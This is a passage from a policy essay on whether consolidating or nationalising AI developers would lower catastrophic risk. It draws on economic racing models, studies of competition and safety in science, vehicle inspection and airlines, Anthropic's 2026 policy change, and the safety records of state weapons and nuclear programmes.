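Reducing the number of firms weakens the rivalry in most of these models. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. He assumes that each laboratory keeps its computing power as others join, and that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories.

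*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which firms share a fixed pool of resources and each divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them builds AGI. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

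This critical number also determines whether restricting firms' computing power is wise. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power might therefore be useful in a crowded industry but harmful once a merger has reduced the number of firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining ones more support.

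Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the state might help without taking over the industry. A public laboratory that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI, and private firms might slow down in response. They expect a firm that credibly commits to caution to have a similar effect on its rivals. In Gan's model, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what they would earn anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. A cautious public laboratory would therefore be a gamble if nobody knew how large the prize was.

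A merger to monopoly ends the rivalry between firms, but the 22 per cent risk in the *Racing to Ruin* example shows that this may not be enough. A private monopolist would still need to be regulated, or charged for the danger it created. The case for merging is strongest if firms would be careful without rivals, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, and weakest if they would still accept a great deal of danger for profit.

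### What the models leave out

None of these models fully accounts for the harm and benefit to people outside the race, so they cannot show what speed would be best for society. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they considered any of society's losses.

The models also include little about how anyone would enforce a common rule. Gan's rule binds all three laboratories, and the model has no foreign competitor outside the rule and no official who might set the limit badly. If the players were countries instead of firms, there might be nobody to impose the rule.

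Perhaps the most important omission from these models is disagreement about the danger. Firms in them may be unsure how capable or trustworthy their rivals are, but they all know how risky the technology is, whereas real developers have to guess. In the *Racing to Ruin* example, a firm whose share of the prize did not depend on its speed stopped after one year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. If it believed the hazard was a tenth of its true level, it would continue for nearly seven years, and disaster would be almost certain. Rivalry would not cause this extra risk, and a charge based on the firm's own estimate of the danger would be ten times too low.

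## Whether competition lowers safety in practice

In those models, equations determine how firms respond to rivals. Economists have also studied how real competitors behave, using records of protein research, vehicle inspections and air accidents. None of these involves an existential risk, but they show how people respond when a precaution takes time or loses them customers.

### Scientists racing to publish

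Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes that includes objective measures of the quality of each team's work. One measure is resolution, the fineness of the detail in the experimental data, which researchers cannot exaggerate.

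Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone began work on it, by predicting its citations from facts such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this scale were 60 per cent more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers finished their structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to about the bottom quarter.

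The main doubt is whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, but allowing for complexity barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which are federally funded to cover many kinds of protein. These groups publish only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, although difficulty should have affected them just as much. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive also chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers may differ from what researchers do in the laboratory, but these are consistent with the archive data.

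The prize for winning these races is fairly small. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication receive 21 percent fewer citations, so the loser keeps most of the reward. If that difference is enough to make careful people hurry, a race where the loser might get almost nothing should create much more pressure.

The damage was mostly temporary, because later teams deposited better versions of the poor structures. Each better version usually required a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, and think it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

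### Inspectors who compete for customers

Vehicle inspections involve a clearer externality. The driver wants the car to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust.

In Chile, private companies inspect cars and the government decides how many may operate in each town. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied 13 local markets that the government opened to additional companies. It used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same car at the same station before and after a newcomer arrived, with unchanged markets as a control. About 90 per cent of cars had passed the smog check before. The new competitor raised the pass rate by 5 percentage points, roughly halving rejections. Air pollution at nearby government monitors rose by about 20 per cent.

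Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals made little difference. Stations became more lenient about six months before the newcomer opened, apparently to gain a reputation for easy passes.

Two inspection companies share a fixed number of drivers and never charge less than the price set in their contracts. If both were honest, they would earn about as much as if both cheated, without risking their licences. They should therefore have settled on honesty easily, but they did not. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that two AI firms will restrain each other. AI firms may have a better chance if they can see what their rivals are doing, since inspection companies can't easily spot a competitor's false passes.

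The study's main weakness is that only 13 markets changed. The estimated effect is also smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend.

The effect in New York was tiny by comparison. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7 per cent of cars fail, one more nearby competitor leads garages to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should fail. The state fixes the price of the test, and garages make their money from later repairs. An owner whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

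Garages do not choose their locations at random, so cars in areas with many garages might be in better condition. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City Police Department. Nearby competitors did not make these facilities more lenient. Among garages open to the public, competition had a larger effect on car models whose tests were easier to manipulate, and new garages were more lenient than established ones.

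Barahona and colleagues think the two results are consistent, because most New York garages already had plenty of competition and one more rival changed little. If they are right, merging five AI laboratories into two might leave most of the competitive pressure in place. Gan's model gives a more hopeful result, with the chance of catastrophe falling from 81 to 53 per cent.

The researchers prefer a single company in each town, but under close supervision. Chilean officials already make unannounced visits every week, and the government can cancel a company's concession. An alternative is to keep several companies and assign each driver to one of them, so that no company can win customers by being lenient. Like a common rule, this keeps the firms separate but removes most of what they gain by cutting corners.

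The same problem could affect the outside auditors that AI companies promised to use under the White House Accord. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors have a reason to be lenient. A government could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself, without merging any companies.

### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Rose (1991) found in *Fear of Flying?* that accident rates kept falling, although many people had expected the new price competition to make airlines skimp on maintenance. Later accident rates stayed close to the trend she estimated for 1955 to 1977, although those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. The accident rate per flight was 54 per cent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

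One study that Rose describes sorted accidents by cause and found that those that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than any other kind. That would be unlikely if airlines had neglected maintenance. Another study followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines had begun to go longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the checks that competition removes may therefore be unnecessary.

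Cheaper fares also drew people off the roads, where they were in more danger. Rose calculates that this would have saved more than 300 lives a year even if the shift was only a fifth as large as one estimate suggested.

Deregulation applied to the whole industry at once, so there is no comparison group, and accidents might have fallen even faster without deregulation. Passengers on new airlines also had about a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, roughly 14 times the risk on established airlines. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, so luck may explain much of the difference.

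Financial strain may matter more than the number of rivals. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year. An airline with a profit margin of 10 per cent instead of 5 per cent had about 5 per cent fewer accidents and over 15 per cent fewer fatal ones. The figure for fatal accidents is much less certain, because the average airline in the study had only one every six years. The link between profits and accidents was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. Rose notes that the result is not an argument for or against deregulation, because that judgement also depends on how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines had been spending the right amount on safety before it.

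However, a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target, according to a summary by BYU, where its author works. Perhaps airlines are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would be enough to reach the target. If AI companies behave similarly, one that has almost caught the leader may be more dangerous than one that is far behind.

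### What AI companies say and do

Nobody can compare today's AI companies with similar ones that have no rivals, so the evidence about them is mostly what they say and do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* opens with this exchange because it suggests that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. The exchange is weak evidence, though, because an executive loses nothing by promising restraint on a condition he does not expect anyone to meet.

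Anthropic provided better evidence the following month, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this commitment was part of the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which defined the levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026.

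Anthropic mainly cited competition when explaining why it had narrowed its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

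In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for published risk reports and external reviewers, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company had in effect replaced a promise to stop with a promise to disclose. Disclosure could still help if it reassured rivals who wanted to slow down, but it does not force any company to slow down.

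This is the clearest case of an AI company weakening a safety commitment and naming competition as a reason. It does not prove that competition was the cause, because a company that only wanted more profit could have given the same reason. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but was not wrong. He reports that many outsiders considered it a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

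Anthropic's defence is that others would carry on if it stopped. But every company in the race can say the same, as the second chief executive does in Venkatesh's story about Alphabet.

In its charter, OpenAI warns of a race to build AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. But the charter's wording leaves room to argue about which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are.

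Antitrust law may also be keeping companies from cooperating. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one. Felstead argues that even a groundless fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together on safety, and Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Some cooperation happens anyway. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise.

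Companies still take some precautions despite competition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies in the *International AI Safety Report* that published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. When testing could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, several companies added safeguards but still released the models. Adding a safeguard at launch costs a company much less than a long delay, and the commitment that Anthropic abandoned involved delay.

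### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI specialists to estimate the danger from 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The table gives the average estimated chance that each of three risks will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

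| Risk | No new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18.0 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |

These estimates are opinions, and they are probably too high. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of an existential catastrophe. Experts could nominate themselves for the panel and rated only the risks in their own fields, so the panel may have attracted people who were already worried. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful forecasters do. In tournaments that counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths, forecasters put the chances by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

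The comparison between risks is more useful than the estimated levels. The panel thought that sensible policies would more than halve the danger from racing but would reduce the danger from centralised power by less. This is a reason to worry about ending the race by putting one body in charge. However, the experts may have had different policies in mind, and the centralised power category includes ordinary inequality as well as the power of a small group.

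### When nobody can learn from the accident

One result from the Chilean study helps show how far this evidence applies to a worldwide catastrophe. The stations that became more lenient about exhaust fumes also became more lenient about brakes and steering, again passing about 5 more cars in every hundred. Pollution rose, but police records show no effect on road accidents. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers still learn about their bad brakes during the inspection, and either repair them later or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair an exhaust for their neighbours' sake. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect might not show up.

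Airlines are closer to the brakes example, because passengers, crews and insurers all lose from a crash and can punish a careless airline. An AI catastrophe would be more like smog, since nearly all the victims would be outsiders. The owners' fear for their own lives restrains them only weakly when the risk is small.

Airlines also get constant feedback. The ones Rose studied had about three accidents per million flights in the early 1980s, enough for investigators to find faults and for regulators to notice a bad airline. Human extinction can happen only once, so there would be no earlier cases to learn from. Suppose that competition doubled the risk from 1 to 2 per cent a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 per cent likely at the lower risk and 82 per cent likely at the higher one, so surviving a decade would give us almost no evidence of which was true. And after an extinction,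 nobody would be left to redo the work, as biologists did with their poor protein structures.

The good record of deregulated airlines is therefore weak evidence that competition between AI companies would be safe, because it depended on visible accidents, customers who would be among the victims, and a safety regulator that stayed in place. The studies of proteins and smog checks are more relevant because they concern testing and inspection, which AI companies also do and can cut short. Judging by these studies, close rivals will probably spend less time on tests, and competing auditors will probably be too lenient. But rushing work on a protein structure only lowers its quality, and studies of this kind can't measure how much a rushed safety test adds to the chance of an existential catastrophe.

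## How safely state-run programmes have behaved

If competing for customers makes firms careless, a public body that doesn't compete for them might take more care. Researchers can test this by comparing public and private organisations that do the same work under the same safety laws. The most dangerous programmes of the last century are harder to judge, because governments ran nearly all of them, often in secret.

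### Public and private owners under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under two American environmental laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about one in nine of the plants and almost one in five of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, nearly nine in ten of them public. The comparisons control for each facility's state, its past violations and local incomes, among other things.

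| What the study measured | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking air rules | 9 per cent more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with the most serious violations | 20 per cent more likely |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | About 20 per cent less likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14 per cent more |
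| Water utilities' failures to test or report | 29 per cent more |

The gaps are small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely to be breaking the air rules in a given year, and a public water utility had about one extra health violation every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro included a much wider range of air polluters, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

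Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find it harder to pay for compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to provide the money. Fines also work less well, because the public pays them, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supplier. Some public bodies can also get help from politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a court case over whether environmental law barred its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress. They quote two political scientists, who concluded in 1977: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

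These facilities were not assigned to public or private owners at random. Public hospitals often take patients whom others turn away, so part of the gap may come from harder circumstances. Many of the water violations were failures to take or report a sample on time, which are a poor guide to the chance of a disaster. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky calls privatisation one possible remedy, but also suggests giving public bodies stronger incentives and more help.

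### Reactors sold to new owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they earned. Critics feared that these companies would spend too little on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes and fires, and their workers received less radiation, although such events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman thinks the profit motive helped, because a reactor shut down after an incident earns nothing.

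Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, there is no sign that a stronger profit motive made the reactors less safe.

The sellers were investor-owned companies too, as Karney (2019) notes in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, so the sales did not test state ownership. Hausman adds that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and the owner of a plant already due to close might skip repairs.

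Regulatory scrutiny may matter more than ownership. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American reactor licensing, found that when a reactor's operating licence took 10 per cent longer to review, the reactor later had about 4 per cent fewer reportable safety incidents. This is only a correlation, but it held after many statistical controls. The transport-risk specialist Andrew Evans reviewed railway reforms in several rich countries, including privatisation in Japan, and found no evidence that they had harmed safety, though few studies existed.

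There is little evidence that removing the profit motive improves safety in industries with an outside regulator, but governments' own weapons programmes usually had no such regulator.

### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

American officials have used the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model for AI. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

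In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the design work, took the problem to his fellow physicist Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions.

Three of the project's scientists set out the calculations in 1946, a year after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The scientists still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported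 it.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the Earth had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been such a chance. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so Compton's limit would have allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Hardly anyone outside the project knew that the risk had been considered.

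The Manhattan Project took less care over people living near the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some families lived within 20 miles. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate them, but it gave no warning and moved nobody, even after fallout reached their homes. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Five days after the test, the project's chief medical officer recommended that nobody should be living within 150 miles of any further test of that size. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had wanted a result before President Truman met Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after the test.

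The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that all five major powers in the war tried to build one, but only the United States made a major commitment, employing a thousandth of its population on the project at its peak. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project as a result. Almost everyone else stayed, and work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Ord notes that the project kept to a strict timetable because the bombs had to be ready before the war ended. Japan, the remaining enemy, had only a small nuclear programme, so the American project no longer had a close rival. But officials still had a war to finish and about $2 billion of spending to justify.

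After 1945 the United States again had a rival, the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb that used nuclear fusion in August 1953. The United States was then preparing a series of hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, carried out the first of them, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT. The bomb's designers had expected about 6 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react.

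The test's commanders knew hours beforehand that the winds had become less favourable, but they went ahead. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. The navy evacuated the people of Rongelap Atoll about two days after the explosion. The AEC called the explosion a routine test, and its chairman wrongly suggested that the boat had been inside the danger zone. Less than four weeks after the test, the next bomb in the series yielded 11 megatons; the original forecast was 4.

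Physicists at Los Alamos correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The laboratory later designed the Bravo bomb, whose yield its physicists underestimated because they misjudged how the lithium in the fuel would react. No independent body had checked either calculation.

### Plutonium, anthrax and reactors in the Soviet Union

After Hiroshima, Stalin wanted a bomb as quickly as possible and put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of the work. From 1949 the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which supplied drinking water to villages downstream. The plant later kept its most dangerous waste in cooled tanks. The cooling failed in one tank and nobody repaired it. The waste dried out and exploded on 29 September 1957.

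Fallout from the Kyshtym explosion settled on roughly 20,000 square kilometres. The authorities moved about 10,000 people, most of them months later, without telling them why, and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

Private managers did not protect people living near the American equivalent, the Hanford plant in Washington State. General Electric was running it for the government in December 1949. That month the plant deliberately released radioactive iodine so the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium production, and local people did not find out until 1986.

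In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk that was making the bacteria into a weapon. According to the defector Ken Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without it. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow band downwind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The programme continued after the accident and moved anthrax production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan.

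Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the leak could not have started a pandemic. Smallpox can cause one, and a Soviet weapons test may have caused the 1971 smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh town of Aralsk, which killed three people before doctors contained it. If it did, the test was the most similar of these accidents to one that could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

Chernobyl was a civilian power station. By 1983 Soviet specialists knew that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to reduce a reactor's power, could briefly increase it in Chernobyl's reactor design, but the operators did not know this. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had revealed related weaknesses, but the ministry responsible for that reactor kept the details to itself.

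On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were about to run a safety test when the electricity controller in Kiev asked them to keep supplying power. This delayed the test by about nine hours, to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The operators broke several rules, and the reactor exploded early the next morning. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town, and told the public only after Sweden had detected the fallout. About 30 people died within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of radiation-related illness.

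### Which causes need a foreign rival

| Programme | Military rivalry | Deadline or target | Secrecy | Outside safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a German bomb, until late 1944 | Bombs before the end of the war | No warning to people near the test | None |
| Castle Bravo | Soviet work on fusion bombs | A schedule of several tests | Misleading public statements | None |
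| Mayak | The American bomb | As much plutonium as possible | Accident hidden for 32 years | None |
| Sverdlovsk | Belief in a secret American programme | Anthrax for weapons | False story about meat | None |
| Chernobyl | Little direct effect | Electricity for the grid | Known faults kept from operators | A weak one |

Without foreign rivals, governments would have had little reason to build the bombs or turn anthrax into a weapon. But many of the missing precautions would have taken almost no time. Waiting for better winds at Bikini might have taken days, in a contest that had already lasted years, and replacing a filter takes minutes. Rivalry is a poor explanation for omitting such quick precautions, unless it had led everyone involved to value output more than safety.

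A state without foreign enemies would still set production targets. *Workers' Peril in the Workers' State* describes the 1960 explosion at China's Laobaidong colliery, which killed well over 650 miners after an electric spark ignited a large build-up of coal dust. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth. Wright argues that the events before and after the explosion reflected how little workers' welfare counted. Foreign rivalry played some part, since Mao hoped to overtake Britain's industry, but the pressure for coal did not come from a military deadline.

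The Cold War may explain part of the Chernobyl accident. The reactor type descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and some of the secrecy came from the weapons programme, so a Soviet Union without a Cold War might have built a safer reactor. But the test was delayed because people needed electricity, which could happen in any country.

Even without a military reason for secrecy, people in state-run programmes would still hide mistakes to protect their careers. Company managers do so too. Tokyo Electric Power, the private owner of Japan's Fukushima plant, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified reactor inspection records. But a state has more power to hide mistakes than a company does, because it can send the police to collect hospital records and order every newspaper to blame an illness on bad meat.

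### When the operator is also the regulator

Until the mid-1970s the AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. It had a similar conflict of interest over weapons, since it exploded Bravo and also advised the public on the danger from fallout. A 1974 law gave the development of nuclear power to one agency and its safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). Safety at weapons plants stayed with the agency that ran them. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to examine safety at these plants, but it can only recommend changes.

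The Soviet Union set up a separate regulator for nuclear power in 1983, but it had little authority over the ministries that designed and ran the reactors. Private ownership does not prevent the same problem. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary commission later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the private company that ran the plant.

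An independent regulator can restrain a public operator. In 1985 the TVA shut down all five of its working reactors after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised safety concerns, and one of them did not restart until 2007. But Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators are generally more lenient with public bodies, even when a separate agency does the regulating. A government that took over an AI laboratory could give another agency the power to stop its training runs, but the head of that agency might have been appointed by the president who had promised that the laboratory would succeed.

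### When states held back

Governments have also given up dangerous programmes. Nixon ended American work on biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as fighting on its borders stopped and white-minority rule neared its end. State control may have made these decisions easier, because no company depended on selling the weapons. But both governments gave up weapons they no longer thought they needed, so neither case shows that a government would stop work on a technology it expected to decide a conflict with a powerful enemy.

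Some restraint was possible even while the rivalry continued. The Soviet Union cut the yield of the largest bomb it ever tested from a planned 100 megatons to about 50, mainly to reduce fallout. After Bravo, public alarm helped persuade the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to ban tests in the atmosphere in 1963. The ban still allowed underground tests, so it protected bystanders without forcing either side to give up the arms race.

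Governments have guarded finished weapons more carefully than nuclear waste. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident or, as far as the public knows, stolen one. This may be partly due to luck. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

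Strict custody of nuclear weapons was in governments' own interests, since no ruler wants someone else to use the country's weapons, but it does much less to restrain the ruler. Gibbons notes that the American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, while some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

### Why accident counts mislead

States ran most of the riskiest programmes, so they would probably have had more disasters than firms even if they were more careful. Suppose governments run ten programmes, each with a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident, while firms run 100 ordinary plants, each with a 1 per cent chance. Suppose also that governments are safer at the same work, because firms would have had a 30 per cent chance of an accident in each of the ten programmes. Governments would still have two accidents on average, and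 firms would have one.

State-owned firms tend to differ from others in more than ownership. A forecasting study of Chinese mining deaths, *Application of Gray Markov SCGM(1,1)c Model to Prediction of Accidents Deaths*, reports lower accident rates in large state-owned mines than in small local ones. The large mines also had better machinery, so state ownership may explain little of the difference.

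Civilian nuclear power allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because states and private companies have both run reactors. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* discusses three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Private companies ran the plants at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl. Human error worsened the accidents at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the American reactor had a strong containment building that kept in most of the radioactive material, while the Soviet reactor had nothing comparable. This counts against the Soviet system of regulation, but three accidents in reactors of different designs cannot show whether public or private owners are safer in general.

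Private companies have also caused disasters when handling very dangerous materials. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people, far more than died in the first months after Chernobyl. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the business that ran the plant.

Secrecy distorts the count in the other direction, because a government that controls the press can hide an accident. Fallout from the Kyshtym explosion covered an area about the size of Wales, and most of the world heard nothing about it for 19 years.

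## Whether centralising in one country lowers total risk

If the United States merged its AI developers into a single project, American systems might become safer while Chinese ones became more dangerous. Everyone in the world faces both risks, so a merger that made American systems safer could still raise the total risk.

### Speeding up in order to slow down

A country that is two years ahead of its rival has time to stop for tests that it wouldn't have with a two-week lead. Forethought points out that a merger might therefore indirectly reduce racing with China, because a project with all the companies' chips could reach the most dangerous stage of development sooner and then wait there longer before China caught up. Forethought places that stage between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable.

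Suppose separate American companies would reach this stage in 24 months and Chinese ones in 31. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What happens | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American companies stay separate | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| They merge and China does not respond | Month 18 | Month 31 | 13 months |
| They merge and China speeds up | Month 18 | Month 26 | 8 months |
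| China speeds up and bureaucracy delays the merged project | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months |

If China does not respond, the merger lengthens the American lead from 7 months to 13. If the United States spends that whole lead waiting, safety researchers get six more months with the systems they most need to study. The world still reaches the point when somebody can move past the dangerous stage in month 31, when China arrives, whether or not the American companies have merged. If China speeds up, the world has five months less to prepare, and if bureaucracy also delays the merged project, the American lead is shorter than it was before the merger.

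The government might not use a longer lead to wait. Forethought warns that if the government had merged the companies to beat China, stopping could be politically harder even though it was further ahead. Similarly, the Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany's bomb programme turned out to be far behind.

### How China might answer

China could centralise too, and Forethought thinks it might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

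A single project might also be easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman note that very tight security would probably concentrate the work, so one military strike could do more damage. A rival might use only cyberattacks or conventional weapons, gambling that this would keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly got into direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about what real leaders would do, because the players in a war game risk nothing.

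One sceptic of this argument asked why any country would start a violent conflict with the United States over AI. Covert sabotage seems more likely than open war, and the United States and Israel have used it against Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage would still slow the American project and reduce the lead that the merger was meant to create.

### A harder target and a bigger prize

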